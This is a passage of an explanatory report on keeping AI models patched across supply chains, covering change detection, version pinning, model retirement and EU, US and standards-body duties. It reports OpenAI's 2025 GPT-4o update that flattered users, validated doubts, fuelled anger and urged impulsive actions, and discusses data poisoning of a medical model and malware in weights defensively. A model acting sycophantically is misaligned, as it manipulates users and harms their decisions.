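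## Do fixes reach the systems that need them?

Suppose the medical vendor retrains its model without the forum page and publishes the result as version 3. The hospital group's servers will keep running the 4-bit copy of version 2 until somebody replaces the file. The group has nothing to install for the hosted model, because a correction takes effect for every customer as soon as the supplier makes it. But the supplier can introduce a new fault just as quickly, and operators may not hear about either change.

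### When a supplier changes a hosted model

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a fault that spread and disappeared within a week. On 24 and 25 April 2025 the company gave ChatGPT users a new version of its GPT-4o model that flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April staff could see that something was wrong. That night they changed the system prompt, which reduced much of the harm. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours and required no action from users.

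OpenAI's tests before release had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but no test measured sycophancy, and OpenAI went ahead. It didn't announce the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle. It has since promised to announce even subtle changes to ChatGPT's models, to let behaviour problems block a launch, and to sometimes let volunteers try new versions early.

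Customers can detect some unannounced changes themselves. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, describe a test that sends a model the single letter "x" and asks for one token in reply, along with the log probabilities of the likeliest tokens. These numbers vary a little between identical requests, so the test repeats the request several times on two dates and compares the averages:

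*S* = (1/*n*) × Σ |*a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ|

Here *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ are the average log probabilities of token *i* on the first and second dates, and *n* is the number of different tokens. The test then shuffles the replies between the two dates many times, recalculating *S* each time. If the shuffled values are rarely as large as the real one, the model has probably changed.

In experiments on open-weight models, this method could detect a single step of fine-tuning. Checking hourly would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 for the model equality test described earlier.

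Chauvin and colleagues checked 189 hosted models from 10 providers every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes across 29 of the models, and 34 of them were to open-weight models hosted by other companies. An operator that rents an open-weight model may therefore lose one of the main advantages of open weights, a file that stays the same.

The test can't distinguish new weights from new software or hardware, or a fix from a fault. It also needs log probabilities, and only 23% of the reachable models on OpenRouter, a popular gateway to hosted models, provide them.

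### Old copies of open-weight models

Nobody can withdraw a model from the computers of people who have downloaded it. Nguyen and colleagues, who traced the sentiment model described earlier, measured how widely unsafe models spread. They searched public code, other models' records and applications for 16,977 Hugging Face models that Protect AI's database listed as unsafe in January 2026.

| Where the flagged models appeared | Number found |
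|---|---|
| Flagged models named in at least one GitHub project | 3,757 (22.1%) |
| Places in code that named one | 21,313, in 5,040 repositories |
| Models fine-tuned from one | 419 |
| Software packages from projects that named one | 185 |
| Public applications on Hugging Face that named one | 1,239 |

The 419 derivatives came from only 136 of the flagged models, and the database had flagged only 43 of the derivatives. Only four of the sentiment model's 24 derivatives had moved to the safetensors format. The other 20 kept the older format, and the scanner hadn't checked most of them. Someone choosing one of these derivatives would probably see no warning, even though its parent had one.

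Nguyen and colleagues also looked at how programs load flagged models. They turned 1,156 non-test Python files from 817 projects into graphs of how information moves through the code, then searched the graphs for recurring patterns. Some programs passed the model's name straight to a loading function. Others stored the name in a variable first, passed it through a function of their own, or loaded the model only under some condition, such as when no copy was already on disk. None of the patterns included a check of the model's hash or origin, though the method looks for common patterns and could have missed a check that only a few projects make.

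In 553 places, the code loaded a flagged model without a safeguard and in a way that could trigger the reported problem. In 261 of these, the developer had left out or switched off an available safeguard, such as PyTorch's weights-only mode.

An automatic scanner assigned the flags, so a flag doesn't prove that a model is malicious. A program may also name a model without ever loading it. The most frequently named model was a tiny one that Hugging Face made for automated tests. Nguyen and colleagues did not confirm any attacks, and their counts don't show whether developers chose a model before or after the scanner flagged it. However, they missed model names that programs assemble while running, and the scanner doesn't look for poisoned training data. The 5,040 repositories are therefore worth checking, but it is not known how many are in danger.

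Scanners such as pip-audit and GitHub's Dependabot warn developers about flawed packages, but developers get no such warning when their code requests a flagged model. Nguyen and colleagues suggest adding a warning to the shared functions that download models from Hugging Face. Several popular libraries use these functions, so one change would reach many projects.

### Models that pile up

Developers also replace models much less often than they update other software. Banyongrakkul, Zahedi and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Models Become Dependencies*, studied 4,988 releases of 323 open-source projects that use models from Hugging Face. The set of models changed in 14.4% of the 2,814 pairs of consecutive releases they compared, while the set of software libraries changed in 38.1%.

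Of the 1,426 changes to models, 88.6% added a model, 8.3% removed one and 3.1% replaced one with another. Where the number of models grew, it typically doubled. Developers mostly added models to give their software new abilities, but about a third of the changes with a recorded reason related to testing. Some developers added a second model just to check the first. An old model can therefore stay in a project long after developers add a newer one.

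The comparison understates how much models change, because the researchers could see new versions of libraries but usually not of models. Version updates made up 39% of the library changes, but only 86 of the 539 models had any sign of a version in their names. An earlier study that Banyongrakkul and colleagues cite found that just 12% of projects request an exact version of a model. If a maker uploads corrected weights under the old name, the other 88% will get them with their next fresh download, without a code change. A correction published under a new name won't reach any project until a developer edits the code.

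A fix can also stall with its maker. Many makers develop their code on GitHub and publish the weights on Hugging Face, and nothing keeps the two synchronized. *On the synchronization between Hugging Face pre-trained language models and their upstream* (Ajibode, Bangash and colleagues, 2025) compared activity on the two sites for 325 families of language models. In the most common pattern (39.4%), activity overlapped only partly, and often one site was inactive while work continued on the other. Only 2.5% of families were updated regularly and together on both sites. Families that started on GitHub took an average of 15.8 days to follow on Hugging Face, and in the two least coordinated patterns the gap between the sites exceeded 100 days.

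These figures measure when people were active, not whether a particular fix reached the other platform. The researchers therefore read 80 GitHub changes from periods when the Hugging Face side had been inactive for at least three months. Most didn't need to be copied to Hugging Face because they only reorganised code or edited documentation. But some fixes to tokenizers and model settings never reached Hugging Face.

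The developers of AraBERT, an Arabic language model, corrected the number of training steps in their GitHub code on 12 March 2020 but didn't upload new weights to Hugging Face until 7 July. Anyone who downloaded the model in between got the old weights, and the developers didn't indicate whether the new ones included the correction.

### Why operators put off a new version

Operators who know about a new version may still have good reasons to wait, because it can be better on average but worse at something that matters to them. Suppose version 2 of the vendor's model answers 900 of the hospital group's 1,000 test questions correctly and version 3 answers 930. Version 3 might correct 80 of version 2's wrong answers but get 50 questions wrong that version 2 got right. Those 50 errors are called regressions, and one could involve another medicine's dose.

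*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) compared older and newer versions of models on six benchmarks to test whether signals such as each version's confidence could predict which answers would get worse. The best signal varied with the task and the update, so operators have to rerun their own questions.

New versions can also respond differently to old prompts. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) measured this for models that judge how relevant a document is to a search. When the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash with version 3.5 without changing the prompts, the regression rate was 4.8% with one prompt and 11.5% with another that used a detailed marking scheme. *AI Assurance* (2026) recommends treating a change of model as a full release and revalidating every prompt.

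Other software may depend on the exact format of an answer. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) gave the same programming tasks to several versions of Anthropic's Claude. Some added explanations to answers that should have contained only code, one wrote JavaScript instead of Python, and one wrapped its results in extra data. A program built for the old format could fail on any of these. The researchers ran the small test by hand. They also saw one model pass a test one day and fail it the next. They took this as a sign of an unannounced change, but it could have been chance.

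Approvals also delay fixes. The hospital group's clinicians may have spent weeks testing version 2, and their approval doesn't automatically extend to a new file with a new hash. Chauvin and colleagues point out that regulators likewise assess a hosted model once and then assume the supplier will keep serving it.

### Pinning, staged release and rollback

Version pinning lets an operator finish testing before the model changes. A pinned copy of a downloaded model lasts as long as the operator keeps the file. For a hosted model, the operator requests a dated version such as gpt-4o-2024-11-20 and relies on the supplier not to alter it.

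A pin also keeps out fixes, so someone has to check regularly for new versions. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends combining pins with continuous monitoring and a set of tests to run after every model update, however minor. It also suggests a few "canary" questions whose answers reveal a change in the model's usual behaviour.

The hospital group could first run version 3 alongside version 2 without showing staff the new answers, then let one ward use it, then switch everyone over. At each stage it should compare the two versions' doses. If it only asked staff which version they preferred, it could make the same mistake as OpenAI, whose trial users liked the sycophantic version.

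If version 3 causes trouble, the group can roll back to version 2, provided it has kept the old weights, prompts, settings and serving software. But rolling back can cause more regressions than the upgrade did, as *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* found for some successful upgrades. In the example above, the group would lose 80 correct answers and regain 50. It would also bring back the wrong dose for the children's medicine, so the group has to keep the filter that corrects that dose until version 3 has proved reliable.

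### When the old version disappears

A pin on a hosted model ends when the supplier retires the version. The two suppliers below promise different amounts of notice.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic's *Model deprecations* |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum notice | 6 months for generally available models, 3 for specialised variants, as little as 2 weeks for previews | 60 days for publicly released models |
| Recent example | GPT-4.1: notice on 14 October 2026, shutdown on 14 January 2027 | Claude Opus 4.5: notice on 23 November 2026, retirement on 22 January 2027 |
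| After that date | Requests fail, but some customers may be able to buy dedicated capacity | Requests fail, but Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights |

GPT-4.1's customers got three months' notice instead of six. OpenAI's policy allows less notice for safety or compliance reasons, but OpenAI doesn't mention either in this case. A customer on the OpenAI community forum complained of a shutdown "without required notice". Operators that reach a model through another company should check that company's dates too. Amazon Bedrock, for instance, sets its own schedule for retiring Claude models.

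Fine-tuned versions of OpenAI's models retire along with their base models. OpenAI is also closing its self-service fine-tuning, and from 6 January 2027 even existing customers can't start new training jobs. An operator with a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 will therefore lose that model eight days after it can no longer train a replacement with OpenAI.

*When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) studied how developers respond to such deadlines by examining public code changes that moved applications off retired models. An estimated 82% of these changes came after the shutdown date, typically more than a month late. The figure was 89% for Anthropic's models, where developers had 60 to 114 days' notice, but 13% for OpenAI's Assistants API, where they had a year.

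Kim estimates that tripling the notice from 60 to 180 days would reduce the odds of a late change by about 78%. But notice can't be the whole explanation, because one preview version of GPT-4 had 183 days' notice and 97% of its users' changes were still late. Developers also had to rewrite their code to leave the Assistants API, which may have made them plan ahead.

A late change doesn't always mean that an application broke. Among the late changes that human reviewers confirmed as genuine, 40% were repairs, while 45% looked like planned work and mentioned no failure. Some of the applications probably weren't in use.

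Switching models usually took little work. Applications that only sent prompts needed a median of 6 new lines of code, though those with fine-tuned models needed nearly 700. In 94% of cases the developer had written the model's name directly into the program, so an operator may have to search all its code to find every use of a retiring model. OpenAI's API can report a model's shutdown date, so a program could check it daily.

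About 8% of the confirmed cases involved a silent failure, in which the application kept running without a working model. One application for identifying dog breeds answered "Golden Retriever" every time. A medical application should show an error when it has no working model, and the hospital group can test this by requesting a model that doesn't exist.

One security benefit of retirement is that it removes a flawed version from every customer's system at once. The medical vendor can't remove version 2 that way.

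### Following one fix to the hospital

Suppose the false doses came only from the vendor's own fine-tuning data, so the AI company doesn't have to change the base model. Version 3 still has to pass through several parties.

| Who must act | What they must do | Where the fix can stall |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Retrain, publish version 3 and say which versions have the flaw | It corrects its code or data but never uploads new weights |
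| Volunteer | Notice version 3, quantise it and upload the copy | The volunteer has lost interest or never sees the announcement |
| Hospital staff who keep the inventory | Match the warning about version 2 to the 4-bit copy | The inventory doesn't list the copy's parent |
| Clinicians and testers | Test the new 4-bit copy and approve it | The tests find regressions, or nobody has time to run them |
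| Technicians | Change the pin and replace the file on every server | They miss a server |

If each of these five steps had a 90% chance of happening within a month, independently of the others, the chance of all five happening within the month would be 59% (0.9⁵). The 90% is invented, but the example shows how a fix can fail to arrive even if most people do what they should.

The volunteer is probably the least reliable supplier in this chain, because the hospital group can't demand a new copy. The vendor also doesn't know who uses the volunteer's file, so any duty to notify its users may not help the group. The group could subscribe to the vendor's announcements and quantise version 3 itself, but it would then be a developer under ETSI's definition and would have to record its own settings and test the result.

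If the hosted model gives the same wrong dose, its supplier has to correct it. The group should keep asking its test questions, because it may not be told when the answer changes. If the group has pinned a dated version, the correction will probably arrive only in a later version, which the group will have to test and then request by its new name.

After installing version 3, the technicians should compare the file's hash on each server with that of the approved copy. They should also label version 2 in the backups as flawed, so that nobody restores it by accident when rebuilding a broken server.

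## What must operators and suppliers do by law, standard or contract?

If the medical vendor finds that version 2 of its model gives wrong doses, whether it has to tell anyone depends on where it does business, whether it charges for the model, and what it has promised its customers.

A law binds everyone within its scope. A company has to meet a standard only if it claims to, or if a law or contract requires it. Official guidance is voluntary, but Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) points out that it can end up in contracts, insurance questionnaires and purchasing rules.

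| Rule | Force | Whom it addresses | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Law | Commercial makers of software and connected devices for the EU market | Reporting since 11 September 2026, most other duties from 11 December 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Law | Makers of general-purpose models, and makers and users of high-risk systems | General-purpose models since August 2025, high-risk systems from December 2027 or August 2028 |
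| Section 524B of the US food and drug act | Law | Makers of certain medical devices | Since March 2023 |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Standard | Developers, system operators and data custodians | Adopted in December 2025 |
| Joint guidance from eight countries | Advice | Organisations that build or use AI | Revised in March 2026 |

### ETSI's requirements for each role

The standard from ETSI goes into the most detail on tracing and patching AI. It uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations.

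| Role | Shall | Should |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Publish hashes of the model components it gives to others | Give operators its records of the system's design and maintenance plans |
| Developer | Record how it obtained public training data, where the data came from and how the model uses it | Record each source, such as a page's web address, with the date and time of retrieval |
| Developer | Provide security patches "where possible" and tell operators about them | Test a major update as if it were a new model, and let operators try it early |
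| Operator | Keep an inventory of its assets and how they depend on one another | Be able to restore a known good state |
| Operator | Justify in writing any poorly documented or poorly secured model it uses | – |
| Operator | Rerun evaluations on a released model it intends to use | Have independent specialists test security |
| Operator | Tell users before updating a model, and deliver patches to them | Check logs for changes in the model's behaviour |

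Developers and data custodians must keep inventories too, and developers must also rerun evaluations on models they take from others.

The difference between "shall" and "should" would matter for the poisoned forum page. A vendor that recorded only the forum's name and how it copied the pages would arguably meet the requirement, but it couldn't tell whether it had downloaded the page between 3 and 9 March.

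The rule on hashes is also weaker than it looks, because the standard doesn't specifically ask developers to sign them.

The hospital group would have to write a justification for its 4-bit copy, because nobody recorded how the volunteer made it. ETSI accepts the lack of another supplier as a reason. The group would also have to assess the risks, add safeguards such as its dose filter, and share the justification with its staff in an accessible form.

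The duty to patch applies only "where possible", which is sensible because no developer can promise to remove every flaw from a model. But the standard sets no deadline and doesn't say how hard a developer must try. A developer that can't provide a patch must have a contingency plan for reducing the risk. It must also tell operators about any security threat it can't resolve, so that they can reassess their own systems. Operators must then warn users. The warning should describe the risk, its possible effects and what to do about it. For example, the hospital group might tell doctors not to ask the system about children's doses until version 3 arrives.

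These duties concern security. The standard covers data poisoning, so it applies if an attacker planted the false doses. If parents on the forum had simply been wrong, the model's answers would be just as dangerous, but the duty to patch wouldn't clearly apply. ETSI also concedes that some of its rules for developers are less applicable to systems that use open-source models, so the volunteer is unlikely to follow them.

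### Advice from eight countries

NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), the joint guide on AI supply chains, is backed by security agencies in Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. According to its list of changes, the March 2026 revision added advice on quarantining data, testing models' performance and revising risk management.

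The guide tells organisations to keep a registry of the model versions they have verified, tested and approved. ETSI asks for an inventory and version control, but not for a list of approved versions. If the hospital group compared its inventory of running models with a registry of the versions allowed to run, it would find any server that still had version 2 after the switch to version 3.

Outside data should first go onto isolated systems, where automated tools scan it for malicious content and signs of poisoning. Only data that passes should move to internal systems. Scanning should catch crude attacks, but it could easily miss 250 well-written poisoned documents among millions.

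The guide also lists key questions that buyers can ask suppliers about each of ten risks. One is, "How do you ensure your training data has not been maliciously tampered with?" No supplier can fully guarantee this, so a useful answer would describe the supplier's data sources, retrieval records and tests rather than just assure the buyer that the data is clean.

NCSC-NZ and its partners go further than ETSI on several other points. They want organisations to require bills of materials for both the AI and the ordinary software, and to use file formats that can't run code. They also warn that attackers can hide pieces of malware in a model's weights, and suggest pruning, compressing or fine-tuning the model to disrupt the malware. An operator that did this would itself have to test and document the new version.

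Their advice on reproducible builds is too optimistic. They say users could rebuild a model from its components and check it with a hash, which can work for a quantised copy but is rarely practical for training. They also say less than ETSI about fixing models, because their advice on patches covers only software.

### Which AI products the Cyber Resilience Act covers

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for "products with digital elements", meaning software and hardware that connect to a device or network. The European Commission published guidance for the Act on 27 July 2026. Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) notes that the guidance isn't binding, but that the authorities are expected to use it to interpret the rules consistently.

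According to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), the act covers software that users download, install or otherwise receive to run on their own systems. It usually doesn't cover software that users only access remotely. The exception is remote processing that an installed product needs for one of its functions, if the product's manufacturer developed that processing or took responsibility for its development.

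If the hospital group is in the EU and its system is not legally a medical device (medical devices have their own EU rules), the act would probably apply as follows.

| Part | Does the act apply? |
|---|---|
| Paid dictation app that staff install | Yes |
| The app maker's own cloud model, which the app needs | Yes, as part of the app |
| Hosted model that the group reaches over the internet | Usually not, because it is only a remote service |
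| Free open-source serving software | Not as a commercial product, but an organisation that supports it may have duties as a "steward" |
| The volunteer's free 4-bit copy | No, if the volunteer is an individual and makes no money from it |
| The vendor's weights, offered for download | Unclear |

The last row is unclear because the act defines software as something that "consists of computer code". The March draft of the European Commission's *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026) describes computer code as instructions that a processor runs directly, or source code from which a computer can produce or interpret them. A weights file on its own fits this definition poorly because it contains numbers that a program uses in its calculations, but a model that comes with Python scripts fits better. The Commission has said that later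 guidance may cover how the act relates to the AI Act.

The act also covers products supplied free of charge in the course of a commercial activity, so a company that gives a model away isn't automatically exempt. Free and open-source software gets special treatment only if its source code is public and its licence lets anyone use, change and redistribute it. Many open-weight models might not qualify, because their licences forbid certain uses or because it is uncertain what counts as a model's source code.

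For open-source software that does qualify, the developer's duties depend mainly on whether they charge for it. A developer is a manufacturer with full duties if they charge for the software or make users hand over personal data for purposes other than improving security, compatibility or interoperability. A donation link doesn't count as charging. If a company offers both a paid and a free version, it has a steward's duties for the free one.

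The act puts most of the responsibility on whoever sells the finished product. If a company built the volunteer's copy into an application and sold it to the hospital group, the company would have to investigate the copy before using it and make sure the whole product met the rules, even though the volunteer had no obligations. The hospital group built its system from free parts, so it has no such company to turn to.

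### Reports within a day and support for five years

Until this year, companies mostly shared information about vulnerabilities voluntarily, as Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues (2026), in *Get Ready*, point out. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, along with severe security incidents. The duty also covers products that were already on the market. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page gives the deadlines:

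1. an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the problem
2. a full notification within 72 hours
3. a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available for a vulnerability, or within a month for an incident

The reports go to national response teams and the EU's cyber security agency, ENISA, through a single website. Open-source stewards must report too, but according to ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026), only to the extent that they are involved in developing a product. ENISA's *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)* page indicates that the stewards' duty starts later than the manufacturers'.

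These deadlines apply to reports, not patches, which matters for AI because models can be slow to fix. Garberding (2026) estimates that a supplier can add a filter in hours and fine-tune a model in days, but needs weeks or months to retrain one. A supplier that can't retrain within 72 hours can still send its notification on time. The 14 days for the final report start only when a fix is available, so a supplier with a slow repair can report later without breaking the rule.

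Most other duties start on 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will have to handle vulnerabilities throughout a support period of at least five years, unless people are likely to use the product for less time. They will also have to test the product regularly and check the components they build in. Most hosted models fall outside the act, and suppliers generally promise only two to six months' notice before retiring a publicly released one.

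A new version may count as a new product if it changes the intended purpose, significantly alters the security risks or affects compliance with the act's requirements. The manufacturer then has to assess it again. Retraining the vendor's model without one forum page probably wouldn't make it a new product, but adding the ability to prescribe medicines probably would.

Technical standards should help companies work out how to comply, and the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act* announces the first.

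The proposed Digital Omnibus would let companies report an incident once, through a single entry point, instead of separately under each law. Taylor Wessing lists six sets of EU rules that the proposal would affect, including the Cyber Resilience Act.

### What the AI Act adds

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a different law with a similar name, has already changed the AI Act. It took effect in July as the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). According to *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026), high-risk systems in listed areas of use now have until 2 December 2027 to comply, and those in products already covered by EU safety laws have until 2 August 2028. If the hospital group's system counted as a medical device, the later date would probably apply.

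Makers of high-risk systems will have to tell the organisations that use them how the systems work and what their limits are. They will also have to keep technical documentation, including a description of the training data. Morgan Lewis thinks a bill of materials based on the G7 list could supply part of this.

Article 15 of the act requires high-risk systems to be secure and robust. The attacks it names include data poisoning and tampering with pre-trained components. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that the article covers how a deployed system behaves when someone tries to interfere with it, not whether the model can be stolen. *Large Language Models as a (Bad) Security Norm* (2025) argues that the article's restriction to high-risk systems matters less now that the Cyber Resilience Act sets minimum security for products in general. That argument holds for an application that staff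 install, but not for most hosted models.

Makers of general-purpose models must already publish a summary of their training data and give documentation to companies that build the model into their own systems. Makers of free and open-source models are exempt from the documentation duty unless the model poses what the act calls systemic risk. The medical vendor may therefore have no legal right to documentation about its open-weight base model.

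Providers of models with systemic risk, which are generally the most capable models, have further duties on evaluation, risk reduction and cyber security. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes a draft code of practice that included protection against weight theft and dishonest insiders. Controls on insiders could also prevent tampering, but they give an operator nothing to check.

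### The United States

The US government has moved away from a single rule for its software suppliers. A 2021 executive order led to two memoranda requiring agencies to collect attestations (here, suppliers' statements about their own practices) and, where appropriate, SBOMs. In January 2026 the White House budget office withdrew the memoranda and let each agency decide what to request based on risk. The executive order remains in force. Agencies can still ask for SBOMs, but a supplier may now face different requests from different agencies.

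Medical devices have a stricter rule, section 524B, which requires the maker of a "cyber device" to give the Food and Drug Administration an SBOM that covers commercial, open-source and off-the-shelf software. The agency may refuse to consider an application if its SBOM is poor. Because the rule covers software components, an SBOM for an AI model could meet it and still leave out the model's training data and the models it was built from.

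A US rule on connected cars, in effect since March 2025, bans certain hardware and software linked to China or Russia, which makes it a useful test of whether companies can find one supplier's parts in their products. The Commerce Department proposed that companies submit a bill of materials every year. After companies objected that the information was sensitive, the department let them instead certify that they had investigated their supply chains and keep the evidence in case officials asked for it.

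If a government applied the same approach to AI models, many companies would struggle to certify anything. For example, an inventory that listed Cursor's Composer 2 but not the model it was built on wouldn't show that the base model is Chinese, and a customer with only hosted access would have to rely on what Cursor said about the model's origin.

### What a contract can add

An operator that pays a supplier can ask for more than the law requires. *AI Bills of Materials (AI-BOMs) and Model Provenance*, from the law firm Foley, gives the example of a factory whose AI inspection tool starts missing defects after the vendor updates its model. Without records of the update, the factory can't tell whether the cause was an attack, bad training data or an ordinary loss of accuracy.

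Many of the terms below come from Foley or from the eight-country guidance, adapted here to the hospital group's hosted model.

| Term | What the hospital group could ask for |
|---|---|
| Notice of changes | Warning before any change to the weights, quantisation, filters or serving software that could affect answers |
| Records | A bill of materials and training history, updated whenever the supplier retrains the model or changes a component |
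| Accuracy | A promise that the records are accurate and complete, with a right to audit them |
| Suppliers' suppliers | A duty to obtain the same information from the companies behind the model |
| Patch deadlines | Separate dates for a warning, a temporary safeguard and a corrected model |
| Use of data | No training on patient records without permission |
| Exit | Continued access to the old version for a fixed period, and return or deletion of the group's data |

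A single deadline for "a fix" would be hard to enforce, because a filter and a retrained model are so different. Based on Garberding's estimates, the contract could require a warning within a day, a filter within three days and a corrected model within two months. It should also specify which tests the corrected model has to pass, including questions that the old version answered correctly. Otherwise the supplier could meet the deadline with a model that refuses every question about children's medicines.

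If a supplier refuses to reveal its data sources, Foley suggests that it let an outside expert review them, leave the records with a neutral party, or disclose more under stricter confidentiality. Foley also warns that a supplier's own statement may not be enough evidence in a major lawsuit or investigation. In those cases, the group would want records that someone else had checked.

Exit terms matter most for hosted models. If the supplier retires a version with 60 days' notice and the group's clinicians need 90 days to approve a new one, the group will go 30 days without an approved model. The contract should therefore allow enough time for the group to approve a new version and fix any problems.

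A large AI company may not negotiate with a single hospital, so hospitals would probably do better to agree on terms and buy together. No contract currently helps with the volunteer's copy, but the group could pay a company to quantise each new version of the vendor's model, record the settings and deliver the file by a fixed date.

### Are the rules worth their cost?

Business groups argue that the EU's rules cost too much and overlap. ERT (2026), which represents large European companies, says that inconsistent and disproportionate duties in the AI Act, the Cyber Resilience Act and the Data Act put these companies at a disadvantage against global competitors. The industry body AAVIT complains that a single incident can require several reports. EU lawmakers partly agreed when they postponed the high-risk rules, saying that late standards and slow preparations by member states had made compliance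 more burdensome than expected.

The complaint about parallel reports is convincing, because a second form for the same incident doesn't make anyone safer. That justifies combining the forms, as the Digital Omnibus would, but not ending reporting. Delaying rules until companies have standards to follow is also reasonable, though operators then wait longer for documentation they could use now.

The case for keeping records is stronger. Morgan Lewis and Foley point out that a company without them may be unable to tell which systems a compromised model or dataset affects. Suppose the hospital group spends 40 hours a year updating its inventory, and the inventory saves 200 hours of searching each time someone announces a serious flaw in a component it lists. The inventory then saves as much time as it takes if such a flaw turns up once every five years. The hours are invented, but the two PyTorch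 flaws and the attack on LiteLLM all became public within a single year. The main benefit, which this calculation leaves out, is that patients are exposed to a faulty system for less time.

ETSI wants each operator to rerun evaluations, which is harder to justify in every case because a thousand hospitals might repeat the same general tests on the same model. They could save most of that work by sharing results for the exact model file, identified by its hash. Each hospital would still need to test the model with its own instructions, documents and filters.

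The exemption for unpaid developers involves a similar trade-off. If volunteers had to support their quantised models for five years, most would probably stop publishing them, and operators would lose useful files. The exemption keeps these files available, but every operator that uses one has to do the checking and patching that a paid supplier would have to do.
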